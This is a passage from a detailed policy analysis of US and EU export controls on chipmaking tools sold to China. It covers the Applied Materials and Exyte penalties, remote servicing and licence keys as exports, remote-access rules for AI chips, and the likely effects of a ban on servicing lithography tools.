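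The rule took effect on 29 September 2025 and was in force for only six weeks. BIS suspended it for a year from 10 November under a trade deal between Presidents Trump and Xi. In return, China agreed to suspend the rare earth export controls it had announced in October, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs. Egan, Fisch and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* that the rule would return automatically on 10 November 2026 unless BIS acted.

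Just before the deadline, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension of the Affiliates Rule to 10 January 2027. On 9 November, China announced a two-month extension of its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). In early December 2026 the Affiliates Rule was therefore not in force, but it was due to return in January unless BIS acted again.

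During the suspension, BIS's list-based restrictions apply only to listed entities and addresses, according to the law firm Fenwick, though supplying a listed company through a front is still illegal. The National Law Review warns that once the suspension ends, companies servicing capital equipment with items subject to the EAR will need specific licences for the affected customers. Service contracts often last for years, so a toolmaker that signs a five-year contract now with a majority-owned subsidiary of SMIC might need a licence for every American part from January.

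### A permitted fab next to a restricted one

SemiAnalysis, a chip research company, describes two SMIC fabs joined by a "wafer bridge", an automated overhead track that carries wafers between the buildings. The buildings work as one continuous cleanroom, but the United States has put only one of them on the Entity List.

In such a place, a tool can help a restricted fab without moving. A machine in the permitted building could perform one step on a wafer that then crosses the bridge to be made into advanced chips. If an exporter of an American machine knew this, BIS could argue that the sale needed a licence under the end-use control, though the outcome might depend on whether the law treats the buildings as one facility. If the exporter reasonably believed that the machine would make only 28-nanometre chips, it would probably have broken no rule, but the fab might have broken one by changing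 the machine's use without a licence.

John Moolenaar, the Select Committee's chairman, raised the same problem, according to Tom's Hardware. He complained that under the licensing rules SMIC's Beijing site, which makes older chips, faced strict refusals, while its Shanghai site, which includes its leading fab, could still buy equipment for older production lines. In this account the bridge joins the leading fab to one that uses 200-millimetre wafers. This is probably a mistake, because advanced fabs use 300-millimetre wafers and would have little reason to exchange wafers with a 200-millimetre plant.

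A tool that is useful for both older and advanced kinds of chips creates the same difficulty even without a bridge. Chinese orders for ASML's NXT:1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, and the buyers said the machines were for older kinds of chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP warns that the buyers could be diverting some of the machines to advanced production, but it does not identify any diverted machine.

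### Applied Materials' route through South Korea

The Applied Materials case concerns ion implanters, machines that fire charged atoms into a wafer to change its electrical properties. Applied made the main modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and normally shipped them straight to customers. The strictest controls did not cover them, and most Chinese fabs could buy them without a licence. SMIC, a large customer, bought 180 Applied tools of various kinds between 2016 and 2020 for about $1.4 billion.

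In spring 2020 Applied's trade compliance group expected new limits on sales to customers such as SMIC and began to plan what it called a "dual-build" process. The Gloucester plant would partly build the modules and send them to Applied's South Korean subsidiary, along with the parts needed to finish them. The subsidiary would complete and test the equipment, then ship it to China.

On 25 September BIS told Applied in a letter that it needed a licence to send such equipment to SMIC. The next day a manager told employees that they needed "to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". BIS put SMIC on the Entity List on 18 December, which extended the licence requirement to everything subject to the EAR.

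Applied sought licences to ship directly from Gloucester but did not wait for the answers. According to BIS, Applied feared that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors. Implanter sales to SMIC brought in $112 million to $150 million a year, and losing all of SMIC's business would have cost Applied more than $1 billion a year. SMIC was also pressing for delivery because a shortage of implanters was delaying the expansion of one of its Beijing fabs.

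Between 23 March 2021 and 3 June 2022, Applied sent about $118.5 million of equipment for 54 implanters from South Korea to SMIC without the required licences. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, each worth about $3.9 million. The 56 violations totalled $126,250,150.

Applied's legal theory was that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment and so made it foreign. Substantial transformation is a customs-law test for deciding where a product comes from. Applied's compliance staff drew up a checklist based on the test, giving particular weight to hours of labour. When a shipment met the criteria, they manually overrode the computer system that blocked exports to SMIC.

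But the EAR do not contain this test. BIS found that the equipment remained American because production had begun in the United States and nearly all the parts needed to finish it had come from Gloucester. Some modules had only been stored in South Korea. BIS also rejected Applied's use of the de minimis rule, which applies only to foreign-made items and is calculated from their controlled American content, ignoring labour costs.

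BIS accepted that the outer enclosure of each implanter and the unit that connected the machine to the fab's automation were not subject to the EAR. Both were made in Asia and went to SMIC from Singapore. The law firm Wiggin and Dana notes that if the products as a whole had been outside American jurisdiction, Applied could have sold them to SMIC without a BIS licence. That would be harder now, because since December 2024 the foreign direct product rule for chipmaking equipment has covered many tools made in South Korea when they go to advanced Chinese fabs.

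In February 2026, Applied admitted the conduct and agreed to pay $252,500,300, twice the value of the shipments and the most the law allowed. BIS (2026) called the penalty its second-highest ever and said that the compliance staff and senior executives responsible no longer worked for the company. Applied must also audit its exports of chipmaking equipment to China for 2026 and 2027. If it does not pay on time or complete the audits, BIS can ban it from American export trade for three years. The Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission closed their own investigations without action, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports* (2026).

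It is unclear how far Applied knew it was breaking the law. Arnold & Porter writes that BIS cited evidence of active evasion, but the order repeatedly attributes the violations to a misunderstanding. The emails leave little doubt that Applied set up the Korean process to keep supplying SMIC. But it also applied for licences and kept a written checklist, which would be strange for a company that thought its plan was illegal.

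The ruling also means that a toolmaker cannot assume a replacement module counts as foreign just because a foreign subsidiary assembled it from components sent from America.

### Sales inside China and the used market

Goods can reach a restricted fab without crossing a border. Exyte, a German engineering company, paid BIS $1.5 million over sales between companies in China. BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH* describes how Exyte's Shanghai affiliate arranged for Chinese distributors to supply 884 items to SMIC Beijing in 2021 and 2022, for use in building a fab. Almost all were flowmeters and pressure transmitters, ordinary products that most Chinese fabs could buy without a licence.

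Exyte's affiliate knew that the goods were for SMIC Beijing but did not realise that a Chinese distributor delivering to a Chinese customer could need an American licence. Exyte itself investigated the sales and reported them to BIS, which may partly explain why its penalty was about half the value of the goods, while Applied's was twice the value of its goods.

The same law would have applied to an American spare part for a chipmaking tool. But BIS penalised both companies for supplying goods, and neither order concerns a repair.

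Used tools can also reach restricted fabs through resale, sometimes years after the original sale. If a dealer in Malaysia sells an American etching tool to an advanced Chinese fab without a licence, the dealer breaks American law, but a manufacturer that sold the machine in good faith ten years earlier does not. A Dutch or Japanese tool that is outside the EAR and already in China can usually be transferred to a restricted fab lawfully, unless its original licence restricted resale.

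Little public evidence exists on the size of this trade. Published accounts of the Financial Times report on upgraded lithography tools name no dealers and give no quantities of parts. The Select Committee recommended that toolmakers sell only to final users, which would remove dealers from the first sale but would not by itself stop an owner from reselling later.

### Engineers who do not work for the maker

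The work itself would have been lawful for most of the outside engineers who reportedly installed upgraded parts in Chinese fabs, unless they were US persons or knew of an export violation connected with the tool. A former employee of the toolmaker might also breach a confidentiality agreement or misuse trade secrets, but it is normally up to the toolmaker to sue.

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much work such engineers do. *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026) estimates that about 350 advanced lithography tools are operating in China. If each needs specialised maintenance every six months, the fleet needs about 700 scheduled services a year, plus repairs after breakdowns. A few former employees could help a fab with a difficult upgrade, but they could not maintain the whole fleet. ASML and the fabs' own staff presumably still do most of the work.

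### Why inspectors struggle to check

In early 2026, lawmakers led by Moolenaar and Brian Mast complained that visits to check how Chinese fabs used American equipment required advance notice and coordination with the Chinese authorities, and could take weeks or months to arrange (IBS Electronics, *U.S. Lawmakers Push to Close Export-Control on Chipmaking Tools Bound for China*, 2026). The lawmakers had reason to stress the difficulty because they were arguing for countrywide controls. But a few weeks' notice would give a fab time to move small parts or change what a machine was making.

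An inspector who arrived unannounced could check a machine's serial number and confirm that it was in the right building, but she would still need the fab's production records or access to its wafers to find out what the machine had been making. Checking a replacement sensor would be even harder, because the sensor might be deep inside a machine that the fab would have to stop and open.

Even the location of a whole machine can be disputed. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told ASML that it suspected one of the company's EUV tools had reached China, according to *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026). ASML replied that this was impossible, according to TechSpot's *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* (2026). EUV tools should be among the easiest chipmaking machines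 to track, because they are enormous and only ASML makes them. Older immersion tools are more numerous, and their parts are far easier to move unnoticed.

The manufacturer often has better information than an inspector could get, because its engineers see the machine regularly and know which parts they have replaced. This supports ASML's argument that servicing helps it keep track of its tools. But ASML also earns money from servicing, so a government that relied on its records would need a way to check them.

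Neither BIS order mentions an inspection of a Chinese fab. BIS built its case against Applied partly on the company's internal emails, and Exyte came forward voluntarily. BIS is unlikely to get internal emails or a voluntary disclosure from a Chinese distributor or repair firm with no business abroad.

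## Does remote access to a tool count as an export?

Remote access to a tool sometimes counts as an export. American and European export rules cover goods, software and technical information, so the answer depends mainly on what is sent over the connection. An ASML engineer in Veldhoven who reads error logs from a machine in Wuhan may send nothing to China, but a colleague who sends the same fab a software update has made an export.

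"Remote access" can mean at least five different things, and the legal answer varies.

| What happens over the network | US law | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| A toolmaker's engineer reads a tool's data from abroad | Not an export to China, though advice or settings sent back may be | The same |
| A toolmaker sends a software update or licence key | An update is an export or reexport if it is subject to the EAR. A key has the same status as what it unlocks. | An update is an export. There is no general rule on keys. |
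| A specialist coaches fab staff by video | An export or reexport of any technology subject to the EAR that she explains | An export of any technology she describes |
| A restricted company's staff operate a tool in a third country | Probably not an export of the tool, but possibly a change of end user | Not an export of the tool |
| A fab uses mask-design software hosted abroad | Probably not an export of the software if the fab gets no copy, but the results may be controlled | Uncertain |

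Not every export in the table needs a licence, because a control also has to cover the item, the recipient or the use.

### The American definitions

As of April 2026, BIS's *Part 734* counts both shipments and transmissions out of the United States as exports. Releasing technology to a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

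In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a definition of "access information", which covers passwords, decryption keys and network codes that open encrypted material. Suppose a toolmaker keeps an encrypted American repair manual on a server in Singapore, and a Chinese fab needs a licence to receive it. A fab engineer who can see only the encrypted file does not count as having received the manual. But an employee who sends her the password, knowing she will use it to open the file, needs the same permission as he would to send the manual. The engineer also needs permission to use the password, because the rule covers releasing technology to yourself.

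Under another provision, sending or storing properly encrypted software or technology is not an export. The material must stay encrypted all the way from sender to recipient, and the provision does not apply if someone intentionally stores it in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. A toolmaker can therefore keep encrypted manuals in Singapore without exporting them there, but the provision does not cover keeping them on a server in Wuhan.

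### Reading a tool's data

Export law hardly restricts a toolmaker from diagnosing a fault remotely, because most of the data flows out of China. Even if the logs contained American technology, sending them would be a reexport to the Netherlands or a return to the United States, not an export to the Chinese fab.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) may restrict what an engineer sends to a foreign fab after finding a fault remotely. Suppose an American engineer in California finds that the part of a lithography tool that moves the wafer is drifting. If she emails the fab an explanation of how to correct it, she exports technology for maintenance or repair. If she instead sends a file of new calibration values that the machine loads automatically, the fab's staff may learn nothing, but a transmission can be an export even if no one reads it. The values plausibly count as technology,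 because the EAR's definition includes information necessary to operate or repair a product.

The engineer might instead take control of the machine and adjust it herself. This resembles an on-site repair in which she uses her skill without explaining it, and BIS does not regard such a repair as a release. Her commands travel from California to China, but it is unclear whether sending a command to a machine counts as transmitting "technology". If it does not, she can do the same work remotely as in person without exporting anything.

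The US-person control may still apply, because it covers the servicing of certain foreign tools and does not require the engineer to be in the fab. The location of the support centre therefore matters. If ASML's American subsidiary runs the session, a US company is servicing the tool and may need a licence for work at an advanced Chinese fab, whereas ASML does not need one under that control to run the same session from Veldhoven.

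### Updates and licence keys

A software update is the simplest case. Sending American software to a Chinese fab from California is an export, and sending it from Veldhoven is a reexport. This is true even though the fab receives only object code, the machine-readable form of a program, and not the source code that programmers write.

European law goes further in one respect, because the Dual-Use Regulation treats making software or technology available in electronic form to someone outside the EU as an export. The exporter is whoever decides to make it available, so ASML exports a program when it makes it available to a Chinese fab on its customer portal, even though the fab starts the download. BIS has a similar rule only for certain encryption software. For other programs, the American rules require an actual transmission, which normally happens when the customer downloads the file.

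Some software and machines also need a key, a code that lets the customer start using them or continue after a user licence expires. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security added a rule that gives a key the same classification as the software or hardware it unlocks. If a program needs an export licence, so does its key, and an export licence for the program also covers the key. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs described the rule as a clarification of existing controls.

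The rule matters most when the law changes after a sale. Suppose a Chinese fab bought an American etching tool in 2023, when no licence was necessary, and the tool's control software needs a new key every year. If BIS then puts the fab on the Entity List, the fab keeps the machine and the software, but the toolmaker needs a licence to supply the next key. Few other American rules affect a tool so directly after delivery. The effect on production depends on how many tools need renewed keys, which toolmakers do not generally publish.

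The rule excludes keys that unlock dormant functions, such as a faster mode that the maker installed but left switched off. Such a key does not automatically need the same licence as the machine. However, BIS notes that adding features may change how the item itself is classified, so an exporter cannot assume that the old classification still applies. Keys of this kind are probably the most useful for upgrades. If ASML shipped a tool with software that limited its accuracy, as Graphien predicted it might, the code to restore full accuracy would seem to fall within the exclusion.

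Other controls could apply to such a code. For example, if it is itself a program that raises a listed tool's output by more than 1 per cent, it may come under the entry for upgrade software. A key that ASML writes in the Netherlands for Dutch software is normally outside the EAR. The EU regulation has no general clause on keys, so a Dutch official would have to decide whether the key was itself software or gave the fab access to software that needed a licence.

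### Coaching by video

During the Covid-19 pandemic, when engineers could not travel, toolmakers guided customers' technicians through repairs using headsets with cameras, which let a specialist see what the technician saw.

If the specialist is in the United States, explaining a repair technique is an export of technology. If she is in the Netherlands and the technique is American, explaining it is a reexport. The exception for standard training and operating instructions may apply at an ordinary fab, but not at one that makes advanced chips. Under EU law, describing listed technology on a video call is an export, just as it is on a telephone call.

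The law can be stricter about remote coaching than about a visit. An engineer who travels to the fab can repair the machine without explaining anything, but over video she has to tell someone else what to do, and she may release technology in doing so. A short instruction such as "Replace the second sensor and run the test again" may not contain enough information to count as controlled technology. A two-hour explanation of how to correct overlay across several machines is much more likely to count.

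### The BIS opinions on cloud computing

When a Chinese company uses equipment in another country over a network, the equipment does not move. BIS first dealt with this problem in advisory opinions about computing.

In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told a company that providing computing capacity was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations, because the provider did not ship or transmit any goods, software or technology to the customer. Sending the customer a controlled program for connecting to the service could still be an export. BIS also warned that US persons could not knowingly support weapons programmes through such a service.

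BIS added in the same opinion that the customer, not the provider, was generally the exporter of whatever the customer produced with the computers. In 2011 BIS applied this to a provider whose foreign network administrators might see customers' controlled data. Since the provider was not exporting the data, it did not need a licence for the administrators. In a 2014 opinion, BIS took a similar position on software that customers use online without receiving a copy.

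The reasoning correctly describes what an export is, since a customer in Shanghai who rents a computer in Virginia has not received the computer. But controls on AI chips are meant to limit computing power, and the customer has received that. The opinions also interpret the EAR, which BIS can change by writing a new rule. In May 2025, BIS warned that US persons might need a licence to support the training of AI models for Chinese companies if they knew the models would help with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

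### Operating a tool in another country

Suppose a fab in Malaysia owns an American etching tool and lets engineers from a listed Chinese chipmaker run it from Shanghai. Under the reasoning in the cloud opinions, the Malaysian company is providing a service, and the tool has not been exported to China.

BIS could counter that the tool has been transferred, because the EAR defines a change of end user within a foreign country as a transfer and the Chinese chipmaker might now be the end user. This argument is stronger if the exporter knew of the plan when it sold the tool, because the Entity List applies when a listed company is a party to the transaction, including as the end user. It is weaker if the Malaysian company still owns the tool, employs the technicians and uses the tool for other customers. The main end-use control on advanced chip production would not normally help BIS, because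 it covers fabs in China and certain other countries, and this fab is in Malaysia.

Using a chipmaking tool remotely also differs in practice from using a cloud computer. A computer can send its results over the network, but an etching tool produces a physical wafer. People in Malaysia have to load and maintain the machine, and the wafer then has to go through hundreds of other steps. Anyone who ships the finished chips to China has to comply with the controls on chips. A restricted company that wants chips from a foreign fab can order them from a contract manufacturer more easily than it can operate the machines itself.

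A more realistic concern is what the Chinese engineers might learn. If their screens show American technical information about the tool, letting them see it could count as a release even though the machine does not move. The same would be true if they travelled to Malaysia and read the manual there.

### Using software hosted abroad

Before a fab can print a pattern, engineers use software to work out what shapes to put on the mask. Light blurs fine features, so the software distorts the shapes in advance to make them print correctly. It also helps split a dense pattern between several masks for multi-patterning. Some of the leading products are American. ASML's own software for this comes largely from Brion, a Silicon Valley company it bought in 2007.

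A Chinese fab could upload a chip layout to a server in Singapore, run American software there and download the finished mask pattern. The cloud opinions suggest that the fab has not received the software if it can only run it, but letting the fab download the program would be an export. Whether a login counts as access information therefore depends on whether it lets the user obtain the program or only use it.

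The December 2024 rule on keys complicates this because it covers keys that give users the "ability to use" software or hardware, and does not expressly require the user to possess either. BIS could therefore argue that sending a Chinese fab a licence key for a program in Singapore requires the same permission as sending the program itself. A key that let the fab operate a controlled tool in Malaysia might also need a licence. That would be a large change to make through a provision on keys, and an ordinary password is probably not a "software license key" under the rule. But the cloud opinions are at least ten years older than the rule, so a provider cannot safely assume that they settle the matter.

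The mask pattern the program returns is easier to control than the use of the program. The pattern may be technology for producing a chip, and if it comes from a server in the United States, it is subject to the EAR. If it comes from a server in Singapore, whether the EAR applies depends on whether the pattern contains American technology or falls under a foreign direct product rule.

The European phrase "making available" could cover more. A Dutch company that lets a Chinese fab run a listed program in a browser has arguably made the program available to the fab in electronic form. The company could reply that it has made only the results available. The regulation does not settle which reading is correct.

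### New rules for remote access cover AI chips

The US government has begun to treat remote use as something it can control, but so far its rules on remote use cover only computing. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China or certain other countries.

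According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres that operate as one are counted together. The rule also applies if a data centre starts serving Chinese companies later, whether or not its operator was involved in the original export. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

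BIS restricted remote access through an end-use control on the chips, not by redefining it as an export. The control treats the customer's access as a use of the chips, which is forbidden without permission. BIS called this "a logical extension of existing controls". Morrison Foerster writes that BIS also made "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier arrangements, so there may be disputes about how far the old position protected data centres before November.

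The control covers AI chips, computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not lithography, etching or deposition tools. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could use the same method for tools, by requiring a licence to send one to Malaysia if a Chinese company would operate it from abroad, but it has not done so. An earlier BIS rule, from January 2026, also focuses on AI chips. It makes screening customers to prevent unauthorised remote access a condition for some exports to China.

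The broader Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department explicit power to control a foreign person's access, over a network, to items under American export jurisdiction. Its sponsors presented it mainly as a response to Chinese companies renting AI chips through the cloud. The House passed it 369 to 22 in January 2026, but it still needed the Senate's approval and does not appear to have become law by early December.

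Chipmaking tools can be such items, so the bill might let BIS control a restricted company's use of an American tool in Malaysia, though BIS would have to write the rule first. The bill would be a poor basis for controlling remote servicing, because it is meant to stop restricted users from reaching equipment elsewhere. In remote servicing, a toolmaker that is free to use its own technology reaches a machine the restricted user already has.

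The annual defence bill released on 8 December 2026 is narrower on this point. It would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, according to Chris McGuire, a former White House official cited in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), an article in the South Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo, adds that the requirement would apply to companies from China and other countries of concern when their use of advanced chips abroad exceeds a certain scale.

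Neither account suggests that this requirement covers chipmaking tools. The tools come under a different part of the bill, the MATCH Act, whose definition of servicing includes remote work. The Cloud Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced in June 2026, is also about computing. It would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

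### How much evidence is there of evasion?

There appears to be very little public evidence that anyone has used remote servicing to evade controls on chipmaking tools. The Applied Materials and Exyte cases involved physical goods, and the Financial Times report on upgraded ASML machines described engineers who installed components on site. These accounts suggest that restricted fabs can get outside help, but they don't establish that the help came over a network.

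Concern about remote servicing rests mostly on inference. Toolmakers can diagnose machines remotely, restricted fabs need help, and former employees with the right experience could advise those fabs from almost anywhere. Video calls don't go through customs, and the only records of them may belong to the participants, so remote help could be common without leaving much public evidence.

Remote support may not replace much on-site work. Fabs guard their production data closely and often limit outside connections to their machines. An independent engineer may lack the maker's passwords and diagnostic software. Many faults require someone to replace a part, and a complicated repair is harder for a specialist who cannot touch the machine. Remote support is probably most useful to a fab that already has capable technicians and the necessary parts.

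The evidence of remote access is much stronger for AI chips. Chinese companies have openly rented computing power in other countries, often lawfully, and BIS (2026) says the November rule is meant to stop such arrangements from circumventing existing restrictions. These rentals are not evidence about chipmaking tools, however, because data centres ordinarily sell remote use and fabs do not.

### Can a toolmaker switch a machine off?

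The remote connection a toolmaker uses to help a fab can also give the toolmaker some power over the machine. The toolmaker can learn from operating data how many wafers a tool has processed and when its parts were last replaced. Control software can limit the tool's speed or accuracy. If the tool needs a periodic licence key, the toolmaker can stop it by withholding the next one. A command over the network could in principle stop it immediately.

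In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines at TSMC if China invaded Taiwan. The report described this ability as a feature of EUV tools, which also need frequent maintenance and updates. Bloomberg did not report that ASML had disabled any machine, and no EUV tools have gone to Chinese chipmakers.

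It is therefore uncertain whether ASML could disable a 1980i in Wuhan. An older DUV machine may have different software, and the fab may not keep it connected to ASML. Even if ASML can disable the machine remotely, a fab that expected a shutdown could disconnect it first. An expiring key would be harder for the fab to avoid, but it works only on tools designed to need one.

Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invader could not operate TSMC's fabs because they relied on constant contact with foreign suppliers for materials, parts, software and diagnosis. Chinese fabs that use foreign tools also depend on this contact, but to a lesser degree. Most machines would not stop immediately if they lost remote support, but faults would take longer to diagnose and some problems might go unsolved.

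Using a remote shutdown as an export control would raise legal problems too. Dutch export law lets officials refuse a future update, but it does not clearly let them order ASML to disable a machine that a Chinese company lawfully bought. ASML might also face retaliation from the Chinese government and claims for breach of contract. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 AI chip, even though Nvidia denied that its chips had any. If Chinese fabs thought a diagnostic connection might be used to shut down their tools, many would probably disconnect it, and toolmakers would then know less about how the machines were being used.

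## What would happen to Chinese chip production if servicing stopped?

The available evidence suggests that if ASML stopped servicing China's immersion tools, most would still work after a year but would print fewer wafers, less accurately. It also suggests that losing certain parts would hurt fabs more than losing ASML's engineers. Supporters of a servicing ban say the tools would deteriorate badly within a year without ASML, while ASML's chief executive says other engineers would take over at once. Neither side has published the failure records that would test its claim.

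### Where the one-year estimate comes from

The estimate appears to come from a December 2025 CNAS analysis, which says that ending ASML's regular maintenance would "significantly degrade" China's immersion fleet "in just a year". Its only evidence is one unnamed expert's view that ASML must maintain its tools about every six months. The American Enterprise Institute repeated the six-month figure in April 2026, citing CNAS. TrendForce's *U.S. Think Tank Flags DUVi Loopholes as China Pushes Toward Advanced Chips* (2025), a news summary of the analysis, changed "significantly" to "sharply". These sources all rely on one expert's remark, so they are not independent evidence for the estimate.

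CNAS gives no method, but it appears to reason that a machine needing service every six months would miss two services in a year, and it says only ASML can do the work. The conclusion also assumes that a machine deteriorates soon after a missed service and that fabs lack the parts and skill to repair it. A service interval doesn't establish either point, because makers usually schedule maintenance well before they expect a failure.

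CNAS also does not define "significantly degrade". If machine availability fell from 90 per cent to 70 per cent, and fabs had to repeat one exposure for every ten good ones, output would fall by about 29 per cent. Most people would call that significant, but the fabs would still make most of the chips they made before.

Graphien, in *Lithography*, expected a slower decline. He was writing in 2024, after Bloomberg reported that the Dutch government would let ASML's licences for some spare parts expire. He wrote that immersion tools often run for months without maintenance and for much longer before they need a part. He expected the affected machines to keep running well into 2025 and perhaps beyond, though each would eventually stop without spares. He and CNAS disagree mainly about how long the decline would take, and he gives no failure data either.

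### How many tools are there?

Published counts of China's lithography tools range from dozens to about 1,400, mostly because they count different things.

The most detailed count comes from the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, which wants to end all exports of immersion tools to China. It estimates that China had received 343 of them since 2012, according to Shilov's *China stockpiled 343 immersion DUV tools for advanced chipmaking* (2026). According to WinFuture's *Großeinkauf* (2026), 270 were NXT:1980i machines, 22 were 2050i and six were 2000i, which leaves 45 of other models. Nobody outside the industry knows how many still run, and ASML's published accounts are not detailed enough to confirm the figures.

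The American Enterprise Institute's "several hundred" refers to the same kind of machine. The report's summary calls them DUV tools, but the body makes clear that it means immersion tools. DUV also includes dry tools, which print without the film of water (SemiAnalysis, *The Gaps In The New China Lithography Restrictions*). Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools* gives a narrower count of only "dozens" of high-end machines.

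The figure of about 1,400 ASML systems in press accounts probably includes every type of lithography tool the company has sold in China. It appears to have no published breakdown, but it is plausible. Immersion tools made up 129 of the 374 DUV tools that ASML shipped worldwide in 2024. If they make up the same share of its DUV tools in China, 343 immersion tools would imply about 1,000 DUV tools. The true total could be well above that, because fabs that make older chips mostly use simpler machines and keep them for decades.

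| Count | What it probably covers |
|---|---|
| Dozens (Tom's Hardware) | The high-end DUV tools on China's most advanced lines |
| Several hundred (American Enterprise Institute) | Immersion tools |
| 343 (Centre for Technology & Statecraft) | Immersion tools delivered since 2012, whether or not they still run |
| About 350 (@lithos_graphein) | Immersion tools in operation |
| About 1,400 (press accounts) | ASML lithography tools of every type |

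A servicing ban aimed at advanced chips would affect about 350 machines at most. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft estimates that Chinese companies bought 179 of them in 2024 and 2025, so more than half the fleet is less than three years old. These newer machines have had less time to wear out, and some may still have been in their crates when the centre counted them.

### Which parts would fail first?

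ASML does not publish failure rates for individual components. The timings below are rough engineering judgements based on how the machines work.

| Part | What goes wrong | How soon | What a fab would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water system | Dirt and worn seals leave bubbles or particles that spoil the pattern | Weeks to months without cleaning | Trained staff, and eventually new parts |
| Sensors | Readings drift, so overlay gets worse | Gradually, from the first months | Calibration software and ASML's procedures |
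| Light source | The laser chamber wears out | A year or two on a busy machine | A new chamber from the maker or a compatible one |
| Wafer stage | The surface that holds the wafer wears, and cables and hoses age | Months to years | Precision parts made for that model |
| Lenses | Ultraviolet light slowly damages glass and coatings | Usually years | New optics, which few companies can make |
| Software | Faults stay unrepaired and any licence keys expire | Depends on the tool | Code, passwords or keys from ASML |

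The light source is probably the most serious early problem. It is a laser that makes each flash by sending an electrical discharge through a chamber of gas, and the discharge erodes the electrodes. A modern laser fires about 6,000 times a second, so firing for a third of the year produces roughly 60 billion pulses. A chamber typically lasts for tens of billions, and even skilled fab staff cannot restore one that has worn out. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University recognised this dependence in *China's Progress in Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, which recommends controls on the specialised light sources used in immersion tools.

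With sensors, a fab may need knowledge more than parts. When a chip's layers are misaligned, an engineer has to work out which of many small errors is responsible, and ASML can compare the machine with hundreds of others. Without this help, overlay (the alignment between layers) would probably get worse before any machine stopped. Advanced production would suffer first, because older chips tolerate more misalignment.

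Losing software updates would be less of a problem in the short run. Graphien writes that many of ASML's past improvements in overlay came through software, such as better correction methods. A fab without updates would miss future improvements but would normally keep the ones it already had.

### What could replace ASML's service?

Chinese fabs have been preparing for a cutoff. According to CSIS, they bought spare parts as well as machines in advance, and in August 2024 a Lam Research executive described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. Nobody has published the size or contents of these stocks. The contents matter because filters and cables would be little help if a machine needed a laser chamber.

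A fab could also strip some machines for parts to keep others working. Graphien notes that most spare parts are common to the restricted and unrestricted models, so an unrestricted tool could supply parts for a more advanced one. This works well when different parts fail on different machines, but less well for parts that wear out at about the same rate on every machine, such as lasers, because the donor's part would be worn too. The best donors would be machines that had never been installed, since their parts would be unused.

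To service their tools, fabs could turn to their own technicians, former ASML employees and the independent engineers who have reportedly already fitted upgraded parts. In November 2026 Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said that teams from other brands would take over immediately if ASML stopped servicing its tools. *ASML总裁急了* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, adds that Nikon, Canon and Chinese companies can all repair DUV machines. However, Canon does not make immersion tools, and although Nikon does, its engineers would not have ASML's software or test data. Japan might also restrict them.

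Fouquet also has a commercial reason to argue that a ban would fail, since servicing brings ASML steady income. Even so, his prediction is more credible for routine work than for difficult repairs. 凤凰网's *ASML CEO当众泼冷水* (2026) reports that Chinese fabs are already building up local maintenance, and a technician who has watched ASML's engineers clean a water system for five years can probably do it alone.

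Chinese companies also make some of the components. Beijing U-Precision makes wafer stages, and Beijing Keyi Hongyuan makes lasers for lithography. There appears to be no public evidence that either company's products work in an ASML immersion tool, where a replacement has to match the original's dimensions, electronics and control software.

@lithos_graphein, apparently the same writer as Graphien, now argues that a ban would backfire. In his view, ASML's departure would leave Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned Chinese toolmaker, free to service and take apart machines worth more than $25 billion. Aishengna could also learn from the machines' data, which ASML uses to improve its designs and which he says even the fabs cannot see today.

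The argument about data is more persuasive than the one about hardware. Chinese engineers can already dismantle an ASML machine that a Chinese company owns, and they have reportedly used parts from older machines in a prototype. Years of operating data from hundreds of machines would be new to them. But if ASML's software now hides that data from the fabs, the data might stay unreadable after ASML left. Aishengna would have to get past the software's protections or add its own sensors, and nobody has shown how difficult that would be.

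A servicing ban could also slow China's own toolmakers, even if it stopped very few machines. CNAS points out that China has a limited number of skilled lithography engineers, so any who took over ASML's work maintaining old machines would have less time to develop new ones.

### What happened after American engineers left in 2022?

The closest precedent is the US-person control of October 2022, which cut off American help with installation, repairs and troubleshooting at advanced Chinese fabs. Americans who worked for Chinese toolmakers had to leave their jobs, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML claims US ban on servicing China chipmaking tools will not hurt*.

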